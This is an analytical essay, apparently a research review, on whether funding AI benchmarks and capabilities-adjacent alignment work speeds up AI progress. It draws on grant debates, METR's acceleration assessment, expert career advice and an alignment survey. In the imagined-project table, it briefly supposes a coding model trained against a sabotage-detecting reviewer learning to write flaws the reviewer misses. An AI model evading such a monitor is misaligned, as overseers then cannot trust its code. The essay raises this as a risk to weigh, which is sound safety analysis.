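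The worry about acceleration applies most directly to the Algorithmic Research Group's project. If a test of AI research ability is good, an agent that scores well on it can help build the next agent. Open Philanthropy wanted the test because it could also give the earliest warning that this is about to happen, and both this benefit and the risk grow with the quality of the test.

### The complaint about agent builders

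Open Philanthropy had refused to fund better agent designs, but in July 2024 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that at least two of the recipients of its funding were professors who develop agents themselves. On his LinkedIn profile, Narasimhan described a goal of building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product, OpenDevin, was an open-source agent for writing software.

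Open Philanthropy had acknowledged in the call that a project might incidentally improve an agent's design while establishing a baseline. In a webinar for applicants in November 2023, Max Nadeau explained that a team would need to put some effort into building a capable agent, since a poor one would make existing models look weaker than they are. But he expected that in most projects "the majority of the effort is spent on performing the measurement".

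This rule is reasonable for a budget, but it doesn't limit the effect on AI development. A team could spend a tenth of its money on an agent and publish the code, and thousands of programmers could adopt it. TheAgentCompany used OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin) as its baseline, so the grant didn't have to pay for a new agent. This also made the benchmark a public test of the product Neubig's company was developing.

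In response to the complaint, one forum member argued that a funder can reasonably pay someone for useful work even if that person also does harmful work. The member saw a danger that the money would subsidise the harmful work, or that someone who chooses harmful projects would have poor judgement about useful ones. They added that with benchmarks the funder can at least check whether it got what it paid for, and that a grant might even draw the recipient's attention away from the harmful work. They also considered "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, because it includes some of the best and some of the worst things people can do.

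This commenter thought a benchmark could both help the world understand AI and speed up research by giving developers a target. In their view, the speedup would matter more as AI came closer to having major impacts. But without the benchmark, developers would probably use another target that was about as good, whereas the public would have no equivalent source of information. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants, mostly from a suspicion that such projects tend to produce underwhelming results.

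The argument about substitutes works only if developers have substitutes for a funded benchmark and the public doesn't. If a similar public benchmark would have appeared anyway, the grant added little information as well as little acceleration. The best reason for this difference is that AI companies can write private tests, so they lose little when a public benchmark is missing, while governments and outside researchers lose a lot. This probably holds for the largest companies, but it is less convincing for smaller developers and academic groups, which rely on public tests to choose between designs.

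Some of the discussion was about cost. The person who complained noted that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. The commenter replied that the grants seemed high at first but normal for academic research. Another participant said that, apart from the benchmarks themselves, funding two prominent academics could make AI safety more attractive as a university subject. This participant estimated that $1.5 million would be poor value if it brought one extra person into the field for a year, but excellent value if it brought ten.

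### Do time horizons feed the hype?

Open Philanthropy's call listed a set of tasks from METR as an example of an eligible project. METR's time horizons have since become a far more prominent measure of agents than any of the four funded projects. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR's time horizons were the main input to the timelines forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI's near future that has reached millions of people, including the US Vice President.

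The usual figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2026 a forum user argued that this measure was useful for forecasting but was one of the worst for AI companies to try to improve, because models score well on it by acting independently for long periods on tasks close to those of AI research. The user accepted that the companies could run similar tests privately, but said that publishing a well-known figure made it possible for them to compete over it.

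A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, considered the project strongly positive overall, while acknowledging that it is hard to draw attention to anything like a time horizon during a period of massive hype without adding to the hype. The researcher argued that AI companies already believed AI could soon improve itself and were openly aiming for it, whereas the public did not believe this, so the measurements mostly informed people who could reduce the risks, such as policymakers and those writing the companies' safety policies.

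The researcher also described what we would see if the main effect were investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models act more independently. Business customers would choose models by their time horizons. Public or leaked plans would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter, much as chipmakers planned around Moore's law.

METR had also taken steps to reduce the competition. It didn't colour its chart by company or publish a leaderboard, it kept many tasks private, and it discussed the risks in its paper. It could also publish less often, seek less publicity or deliberately make the benchmark worse, but the researcher didn't find any of these options attractive in current conditions. Someone who appeared to work at an AI company added that outsiders exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks. They said the company had its own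 reasons to work on long tasks and AI research, and that METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it".

Both of these people have a stake in the answer. The METR researcher's list is still helpful because it shows what evidence would count against METR.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, describes how a company could train its models to score higher on METR's time-horizon measure. During 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could buy or generate more problems of those kinds, and getting one or two extra tasks right would noticeably raise its result. The essay's author suspects that the chart has influenced major investment decisions, but had "not been in any boardrooms".

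The essay argues that companies were already working on these skills for other reasons, as OpenAI openly was for its Codex programming models, and that METR happened to measure the same skills. It doesn't accuse companies of gaming the chart. The argument is a criticism of METR's accuracy, but if this is right, it also partly answers the charge of acceleration, because METR's measure followed developers' priorities rather than setting them. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the particular curve METR fits to its data. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the results.

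Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure as models improve. Harder tasks would help METR tell the best models apart, but they would also give developers a new description of what their models can't yet do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models.

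METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI's help with AI research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

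These figures depend on how METR did the analysis. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other ways of handling the benchmarks, as Lorica notes, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. METR also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

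Benchmarks could have contributed to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, not only to the other 20%. Suppose SWE-bench led a company to train a better programming agent, and its researchers then used the agent to develop the next model. METR would correctly attribute the gain to AI, even though a benchmark had helped produce that AI.

The comparison period is also a problem because it began four months after Open Philanthropy opened its call and includes the months when the funder made many of the grants. If the benchmarks sped up progress in 2024 and 2025, they raised METR's baseline rate, which makes the later acceleration look smaller. METR's ratio could therefore be correct without showing the benchmarks' effect.

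The likely size of the effect is also a difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides a simple model for estimating it. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In the model, a system's capability depends on effective compute, E, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A:

E = A × C

The growth rates of A and C add up to the growth rate of E. If E starts to grow twice as fast while C grows as before, A has to supply all the extra growth. Writing g for a growth rate before the acceleration, the growth of A must rise by a factor of

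k = 2 + g(C) / g(A)

If compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency, k is 2.5, and if the two had been growing equally fast, k is 3. Cotra starts with these values as the limits of the estimate, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers need time to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with no extra computing power for experiments would then require labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

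Under the same model, a benchmark's effect might be small. If a new benchmark made researchers' labour 2% more productive by helping them notice sooner which ideas work, the rate of discovery would rise by about 1%. Since efficiency accounts for half to two-thirds of the growth in capability, overall progress would speed up by 0.5% to 0.7%, or about two days over a year. The 2% is invented, but even an effect ten times as large would be hard to detect when the estimate of overall acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3.

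Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in preparing its report. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, publishing a study of how fast AI is advancing can speed up AI progress, and the most useful parts are the riskiest to publish. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors, and the public can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

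### What would isolate the effect

The most direct evidence would be developers' own records of which tests their staff looked at when choosing between two versions of a model, which training tasks they bought or wrote, and when. If purchases of office-work tasks rose sharply after the release of TheAgentCompany and purchases of other tasks did not, the benchmark would be a plausible cause. An evaluator with the access METR had at Anthropic could check this. Several companies would have to grant this access, because one company's records can't show what its competitors did.

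Open Philanthropy also has useful records of the proposals it turned down, some of which must have been nearly good enough to fund. Checking what happened to those ideas would cost little. If other people soon built similar benchmarks without the funder's help, then the funded benchmarks would probably have appeared soon without grants too, and the grants brought them forward by a few months at most. If nobody built anything similar for years, the grants had a larger effect, both good and bad.

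A funder could also run an experiment. Suppose it had twenty finished benchmarks, published ten chosen at random, and kept the other ten back for a year while testing new models privately on all twenty. The estimated effect of publication would be

average gain on published benchmarks − average gain on withheld benchmarks

If scores rose by 30 points on the published tests and 24 on the withheld ones, publication would account for about 6 points. That would probably be an underestimate, because training on one skill tends to improve others, including those in the withheld tests. The estimate would also be noisy with only twenty benchmarks, and it would not convert directly into days of acceleration. For a year, the public would also lack half of the information that justified the grants.

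All of these methods measure the benchmarks' harm, but Cotra predicted in 2023 that the benefits would be larger. Testing that prediction would require finding decisions that the benchmarks changed. METR's assessment suggests looking at thresholds in companies' safety policies. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which applies when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it might cross it imminently. Applying the threshold requires measuring capabilities, but METR's evidence came from Anthropic's internal data. The example therefore supports measurement in general but doesn't show that the $25 million was well spent.

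In its public updates to the call, Open Philanthropy gives the total awarded, links to examples of grants and announces a new call, opened in February 2025. It doesn't review the prediction, and its original statement that the risks of acceleration were real but smaller than the benefits remains unchanged on the page. The new call offers money for benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, research on evaluation methods, and better access to AI systems for outside evaluators. This is closer to what Uesato had asked for in the survey, though Open Philanthropy doesn't present it as a response to concerns about acceleration.

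Cotra has revisited other predictions. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts of AI progress for the year, and a month later wrote that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Cotra could check those forecasts against time horizons. The 2023 prediction included no estimate of how many days closer the benchmarks would bring powerful AI, and no list of the decisions they were supposed to improve.

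## Written advice from eleven anonymous experts

Eleven months before Cotra's survey, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked a related question and requested written answers instead of ticked boxes. It asked whether someone who hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe should take a job that also makes AI systems more capable, since such jobs often offer the best training or the most relevant research. It put the question to the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing that they held a range of views, and 11 replied. It published the replies in full with minor edits, calling the writers Expert 1 to Expert 11. The article came out in October 2022, according to its Portuguese translation, Hilton's *Conselhos anônimos* (2022).

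The question was about jobs, and a job training larger models can speed up AI without producing any safety research. But several of the experts also wrote about research projects, and most of their arguments apply to both jobs and projects.

### Less time to prepare

Experts 3 and 5 were the most strongly opposed. Both feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive before researchers knew how to align it, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Expert 3 thought humanity would then probably destroy itself, because it can't coordinate well enough to stop the most mistakenly optimistic developer from releasing an unsafe system, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Work that hastens AGI would also hasten this catastrophe, which for Expert 3 completely outweighed benefits such as the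 chance to influence colleagues.

Expert 3 partly accepted the common reply that good alignment research has to wait for more capable systems, but pointed out that some problems take years of work done in sequence. In their example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity survives for 5 years after AGI arrives. If progress carries over, those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem, and the other half takes 10 years of work before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives after 9 years instead, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved when the 5 years end.

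In this example, a year of work with AGI is worth two years without it, the same ratio that Christiano guessed in 2023. But none of the time lost to acceleration is regained later, so r is zero in Christiano's formula, rv − 1, and every day of acceleration loses a full day.

Neither expert ruled out all capabilities work. Expert 3 would tolerate it in a team that focuses on alignment, works strictly in private and can recognise when a system isn't safe to release. But Expert 3 warned that most teams that promise secrecy first publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" leading to their discoveries. Expert 5 objected most to spreading capabilities by publishing advances, releasing models and code, or making AI companies look like a good investment. Expert 5 found it acceptable to work at a company that stays behind the leading edge and keeps its research closed, but rejected "paper-thin excuses" about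 how capabilities work might one day help alignment.

Expert 9 agreed that time was short. The expert added that a few top researchers account for much of the field's progress, so when one of them chooses safety over capabilities, it both gains time and speeds up alignment.

### Work that is both safety and capabilities

Expert 2 defended research that is closely tied to capabilities, though without high confidence, and gave amplification as an example. In amplification, people use AI systems to help answer questions too hard for them alone, then train better systems on the results. Expert 2 argued that a complete solution to alignment includes such methods, so it would be a mistake for everyone worried about AI to stick to purer safety work.

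Expert 8 doubted that anyone can reliably draw the line between safety and capabilities research. Several years earlier, interpretability had seemed peripheral to the most extreme risks, but by 2022 many people considered it a valuable long-term bet. Expert 8 expected the same to happen with topics that then looked like capabilities, such as continuous learning and coping with unfamiliar data. If that is right, a field that avoids these topics will lack expertise it later needs. This is a good argument for having some people who know them, but a weaker argument that advancing them early does more good than harm.

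Expert 8 also tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field. If progress grows in proportion, each year of that person's work brings AI forward by about an hour and a half. Expert 9's point about talent is an objection to this estimate, since a researcher who contributes 100 times the average would bring AI forward by six days a year. Expert 8 also assumed that losing time now reduces safety only a little, which Expert 3 denied, and noted that the argument doesn't apply to large labs or funders. The argument therefore can't justify a grant programme like Open Philanthropy's.

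### Small harms and mixed effects

Expert 10 thought the effective altruism community worried too much about speeding up capabilities. In this expert's view, doing so is bad, other things being equal, but one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect. The benefits can easily be larger, because the employee helps the company do better safety research and become more influential, and gains skills and connections to use later. Experts 3 and 10 agreed that acceleration is harmful but gave nearly opposite advice, mainly because they disagreed about how the harm from one job compares with the good that can come from it.

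The size of the harm also depends on the job. Expert 1 thought a junior engineer at an AI company probably gains enough skill to outweigh the harm, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities work. But Expert 1 advised against raising money for such a company or hyping its results, unless the employee really trusts the company. These jobs can greatly increase capabilities and teach little that is useful for safety.

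Expert 4 listed six considerations of similar size. Three were reasons to take such jobs or bring AGI forward: concerned people would gain relevant skills, they could build support for safety inside companies, and fewer developers would be building AGI at the critical time. Two were reasons against acceleration: there would be less time for alignment and governance, and less time for concerned employees to reach senior posts. The sixth was that there would be less time for geopolitics to change, which could be good or bad.

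Expert 4 concluded that nobody should be confident in any answer, but suggested that people could take a capabilities job to learn, provided they kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading about it. Otherwise they might come to share their colleagues' views without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The expert advised against lobbying from inside except from a very senior position.

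80,000 Hours also published a reply from Expert 11, who thought the risk depended mostly on whether the first two to five companies to develop very powerful AI could deal with each other in good faith and agree on rules. In Expert 11's view, a capabilities job would be worthwhile if the employee honestly reduced by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. Expert 11 was unusual in naming a threshold, although it is hard to see how an employee could tell whether they had reached it.

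### Expert 6's questions, applied to an imagined project

Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was good or bad, and proposed six questions to ask instead. The most important distinction was whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI, for example by making large models more efficient to train.

Suppose five researchers want to build a reviewer, a model that reads code written by AI agents and flags hidden flaws, including deliberate sabotage. The figures below are invented.

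| Expert 6's question, shortened | Answer for the imagined reviewer |
|---|---|
| Does it bring AGI closer directly? | Slightly. Companies could use its verdicts to train better coding models, which would speed up AI research. Others are building similar tools, so the project gives developers the method only two months early. |
| Does it encourage others to invest? | Barely. A tool for finding flaws is less exciting than a new chatbot, and it may attract some people to safety. |
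| Does it make progress around the time of AGI slower or faster? | Neither, since it doesn't change spending on large models. |
| Does it change the risk of misalignment? | It lowers the risk if people act on the warnings. It could raise the risk if a coding model, trained to satisfy the reviewer, learns to write flaws that the reviewer misses. |
| Does it help alignment research? | Yes. Researchers can check work done by AI agents two months sooner. |
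| How will the team use and share it? | The team publishes its findings but gives the reviewer only to groups that agree not to train models on its verdicts. |

If the reviewer speeds up AI progress by 1% during those two months, AGI arrives about 0.6 days sooner. The world gets one useful safety tool 60 days early but has 0.6 days less to prepare for everything else. On these figures, the project is worthwhile unless one day of general preparation is worth more than 100 days of early access to the reviewer. If the project instead removed a bottleneck and sped up progress by 20%, AGI would arrive about 12 days sooner, and the 100-day threshold would fall to 5 days.

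The last row of the table could change both sides of the comparison, because restricting access makes companies less likely to use the reviewer for training but also keeps it from some safety researchers. A single leak would undo the restriction, and Expert 6 warned that such precautions can be brittle.

Expert 6 recommended discussing a project like this with others first, and thought most of those discussions should end with a decision to go ahead. A single project that isn't trying to speed up AI has very little effect compared with the many that are. That is reasonable advice for one team, but a funder who supports 100 such projects brings AGI forward by 60 days on the same assumptions, and should consider their combined effect. Expert 6 was more worried about openly published work on bottlenecks, which was "probably net harmful, but not obviously so". Students could simply choose the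 project that would teach them the most.

### Prose instead of votes

A five-point scale would have hidden most of this detail. Experts 3 and 5 would probably both have chosen the negative end, with no way to record their exceptions for private work, and Expert 8 could not have distinguished between individuals and funders. The written replies also show what evidence might change an expert's mind. A study of how quickly AI companies make their training more efficient could influence Expert 6, but Expert 11 would need to know whether the companies trust each other.

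The replies don't give a collective verdict. Expert 7 wrote one sentence, which recommended scepticism by default but allowed some exceptions, while Expert 6 wrote a short essay. Readers can't tell how much weight either deserves. The number of opponents also depends on interpretation. Four of the 11 experts (3, 5, 7 and 9) advised against capabilities work by default, but someone else might leave out Expert 7 because of the exceptions, or add Expert 6 because of the warning about bottlenecks.

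Half of the 22 experts also didn't reply. If four of the 11 who did were opposed, the share among all 22 could be anywhere from 18% to 68%, depending on the views of the other 11. Cotra's result held up under the same kind of worst-case assumption, partly because more of that panel answered. Because writing an essay takes longer than ticking a box, people with strong or elaborate views may have been more willing to reply.

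80,000 Hours thought the replies probably represented the whole group's range of views reasonably well. It was in a good position to judge, since it knew beforehand that the group disagreed. But the range doesn't show how many experts held each view. A panel of 20 optimists and two pessimists has the same range as one with those numbers reversed.

### How the career advice changed

80,000 Hours weighed the replies in a career review published in June 2023 and now called *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). In the first version, it concluded that advancing capabilities in general was "probably harmful", because it leaves less time to reduce the risks. Experts 3 and 5 had the same main concern, but 80,000 Hours didn't adopt their near-ban. It expected many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, to do no harm. Much of its practical advice closely followed other replies, including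 Expert 1's warning about the psychological influence of a workplace, Expert 6's list of ways to make training more efficient, and Expert 10's advice to pay attention to what one's employer is doing.

The advice became more cautious in August 2024, when Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about working for the leading companies. The revised review describes how several senior safety staff left OpenAI and how agreements had stopped former employees from criticising the company. The 2023 version had warned readers about work on training efficiency and about jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. The 2024 version added sales, design, human resources and operations, and advised readers to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about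 it as a force for good.

As a rule of thumb, the revised review advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, with exceptions, mainly for safety jobs. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does this.

The review also quotes Expert 8's calculation about NeurIPS in a note. 80,000 Hours is wary of the reasoning, because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely. It is less sympathetic to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because a company presumably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and doing harmful work better makes things worse.

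This was still the advice in 2026, with some small updates. That year 80,000 Hours also addressed people already working at the companies. *What should you do next?* urges them to use their expertise and influence now, since both "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities, and Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. The page doesn't return to how much employees' work accelerates AI.

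### What anonymity bought and what it cost

Some of the experts might not have written the same things under their own names. Expert 9 called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI to get better experiments or to help a friendlier company win, and attributed the first reason to some organisations close to effective altruism. Expert 1 suspected that people at AI companies come to believe alignment will be easy partly through motivated reasoning. A writer who worked for such a company, or needed a grant from someone who agreed with the company, could have put the job or the grant at risk by saying so openly.

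Anonymity protected the experts only partly. 80,000 Hours knew who had written each reply, so anyone worried about what it thought of them still had a reason to be tactful. AI safety was also a small field in 2022, and regular readers of its forums may recognise a distinctive writer from a few paragraphs of lightly edited prose.

Because the experts are anonymous, readers can't check them for conflicts of interest. When the career review cites an article by Holden Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An anonymous expert with a similar stake could recommend working at an AI company, and readers wouldn't know about the stake. Readers also can't check an expert's track record or find out whether the expert later took the kind of job they had advised against, as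 they can with the people who signed their answers to Cotra.

80,000 Hours could have avoided some of this loss by stating each expert's type of employer and any financial interest in an AI company. The descriptions would have to stay vague, because "academic with shares in an AI company" might fit only one or two people in the field. 80,000 Hours also ran two follow-up surveys for the career review. If it had invited the same people and published their answers under the same numbers, readers could have seen who had changed their mind, and why.

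## What alignment researchers think, and what they believe their colleagues think

The experts who wrote for 80,000 Hours gave detailed opinions that are hard to tally. In early 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit software company that also does alignment research, asked about 125 people whether they agreed with a series of short statements. Two of the statements were about safety research that might advance capabilities. Respondents also guessed what their colleagues believed, and their guesses on these two statements were quite inaccurate.

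### The statements and the answers

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong. In its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, it offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each alignment researcher who completed the anonymous form. The form covered views on alignment, personality, moral values and attitudes to risk.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop published the results in May 2024 in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A follow-up essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, gives the approximate share who disagreed with the two statements about capabilities.

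| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed | Neutral or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." | About 70% | About 30% |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." | About 65% | About 35% |

The right-hand column includes people who chose the middle of the scale, who may have had a balanced opinion or no opinion. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 poll on other alignment topics, acknowledges that it couldn't tell these two groups apart either.

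According to Berg and colleagues, respondents expected a very different result, predicting that the community would see capabilities progress and alignment progress as fundamentally incompatible.

### How two questions reveal a gap

AE Studio presented each statement twice, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X". If the two sets of answers differ, either the respondents are wrong about what their colleagues think or the respondents don't represent the community.

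In psychology, pluralistic ignorance means that many people privately reject a view they believe most others hold. The classic example is Prentice and Miller's 1993 study of drinking at Princeton University, summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026). Students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student was. They couldn't nearly all be below the average, so many must have misjudged their peers. In one part of the study, with 242 students, the same pattern appeared whether people rated themselves or others first. AE Studio always asked for people's own views first, but this result suggests that the order alone didn't create the gap it found.

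Berg and colleagues compare their finding to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others agree with them, but their finding is close to the opposite.

The wording of the second question makes the size of the gap hard to judge. Suppose 70 out of 100 people disagree with a statement, and all 100 know this. If asked whether the community believes the statement, all of them could reasonably answer "somewhat disagree". A chart would then show 70% disagreement in people's own views and 100% in their predictions, although nobody had made a mistake. The distance between the two charts therefore doesn't measure error, though this can't explain predictions that lean the wrong way, as they did in AE Studio's survey. Berg and colleagues suggest that a future tool could let people predict the whole distribution of answers.

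*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey, had a better format. It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, to predict what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They chose from five ranges, such as 40–60%, so each prediction could be checked against the actual percentage. The survey also had no neutral option, but respondents could say that a question was badly posed or that they knew too little to answer. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought benchmarks were useful, and how many thought larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field.

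AE Studio's respondents accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found most promising, but three of their other predictions made the community look more pessimistic than the sample was. They overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work and how likely they were to expect AGI within five years, and underestimated how hopeful they were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. One possible reason is that pessimists are more visible. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers learn about their field partly through social media and talks, which amplify people who are already prominent or controversial. Some of AE Studio's respondents also complained in written comments that a few thought leaders had too much influence.

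### What a mistaken impression could cost

A researcher who overestimates how many colleagues object to a kind of work may avoid it for no good reason. Michael et al. give the example of an early-career researcher who drops a topic they consider important because they expect reviewers not to value it.

Misjudging colleagues' views also affects people who try to avoid the unilateralist's curse by following their best guess at how colleagues would vote. If researchers guess as AE Studio's sample did, conscientious researchers will abandon projects they wrongly believe most colleagues oppose, and the field will lose their work while less considerate people continue theirs.

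It is unclear how often this happens. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* describes an alignment community becoming paralysed by fear of speeding up AI. One of its examples is MIRI, which decided in 2018 to keep most new research private by default. Staff were wary of even talking to other alignment researchers, in case their way of thinking spread to OpenAI. The essay quotes a later admission that they hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

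But MIRI's staff were acting on their own estimate of the danger, so correcting their impression of other people's opinions might not have changed anything. The essay's other examples are mostly public appeals for caution. These could make disapproval seem widespread, but they don't show that anyone gave up a project because of it.

A researcher accepted many of the downsides listed in the essay but defended deciding case by case. The researcher argued that someone else will eventually publish any idea that is essential to building AGI, and thought it clearly better to wait until then before discussing it openly. The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and considered only how to reduce the risk. The researcher thought this was confused, because having more time is one way to reduce the risk.

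AE Studio could also have asked, "In the past year, have you changed or dropped a project because you expected colleagues to disapprove?" Comparing the answers with respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views would show whether those who predicted the most hostility were also the most likely to have changed or dropped a project.

### Do the respondents expect little acceleration?

Berg and colleagues interpret the answers to mean that respondents think capabilities research is already moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much. Neither statement mentions this reason, and people with quite different beliefs could reject the first statement, as these invented respondents do.

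| What the respondent believes | Why they disagree with the statement |
|---|---|
| Alignment research adds almost nothing to the pace of AI. | There is little harm to prevent. |
| It brings powerful AI months closer but makes it much safer. | The benefit is larger than the harm. |
| Some alignment projects do serious damage. | The rule would also stop the good projects. |
| Faster progress in AI is welcome. | There is no harm to prevent. |

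Only the first of these people holds the view that Berg and colleagues attribute to the group. The third is easy to overlook. Almost any useful project has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, even if it is one in a thousand, so agreeing with the statement would mean ruling out most of the field. Even Expert 5, one of the strongest opponents of capabilities work in the 80,000 Hours collection, made exceptions for research that stays private, so could have disagreed with such a broad rule.

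Responses to the second statement are even weaker evidence about acceleration. A company can pursue both goals, and several do. Someone could think this is reckless and still deny that the goals are mutually exclusive. A footnote in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer write-up of the results, reports that two respondents told AE Studio they found the questions about capabilities unclear.

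Over 60% of respondents to the survey also supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". If 70% rejected the ban on risky alignment research, at least 30% of the sample must have held both views. These people probably don't welcome faster progress, so the last row of the table probably doesn't describe them, but any of the other three rows could.

Berg and colleagues call for a more precise follow-up. Respondents could estimate how many days sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the past year's alignment research, then predict the median answer from other respondents. Their answers would be guesses, but they would at least be about acceleration.

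### Who answered

One LessWrong commenter said they started the survey but gave up because it was long and had compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They also thought an unfamiliar for-profit company would put many people off, and expected those who finished to be more junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents came from roughly two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. The company added that $40 for 15 minutes works out to $160 an hour.

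The figures on funding and experience are good evidence that the respondents were not mostly hobbyists. The list of organisations is weaker evidence, since one reply was enough to put an organisation on it. The hourly rate doesn't show who was willing to take part, and one respondent who timed the survey needed 30 minutes, which halves the rate. Most of the sample was under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, whereas everyone on Cotra's list had done several years of full-time work.

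The donation may also have attracted a particular group. AE Studio paid it only for researchers with current grant funding, and 37 of the 93 donations it listed went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One respondent had heard about the survey in the camp's chat group, took part largely for the donation, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for funds could explain why so many donations went there.

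The same respondent found that about 55% of people who had published a paper on alignment supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio says its main results hold up when readers filter the sample in ways like this. It has posted the anonymised answers and the code for its analysis tool in its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can make the same comparison for the two statements about capabilities.

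Of the researchers who answered AE Studio's survey, 70% disagreed with the first statement. Whether most of the field also opposes a ban depends on how much of it the survey missed. If the survey missed half the field, an even split would require 30% of the missing researchers to disagree. If it missed four-fifths, the figure would be 45%. Published and unpublished researchers differed by 20 points over a pause, so an even split is possible.

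Michael and colleagues defined their population as people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, which let them estimate their coverage. They counted 6,323 such people and heard from 327, about 5%. Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents compared with 35% of the main professional association's members. No similar list of alignment researchers existed.

The gap between respondents' own views and their predictions of colleagues' views depends even more on the sample. If established researchers are more wary of capabilities work than the newcomers who took the survey, the newcomers may have predicted the wider community's views correctly.

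### AE Studio's interest in the answer

AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment and is particularly interested in methods that make AI systems both safer and more capable. Berg and colleagues were open about the preference for neglected approaches and presented several of their survey results as reasons to fund them. Four months later, in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the company used the survey to introduce its argument for methods that improve both safety and capabilities.

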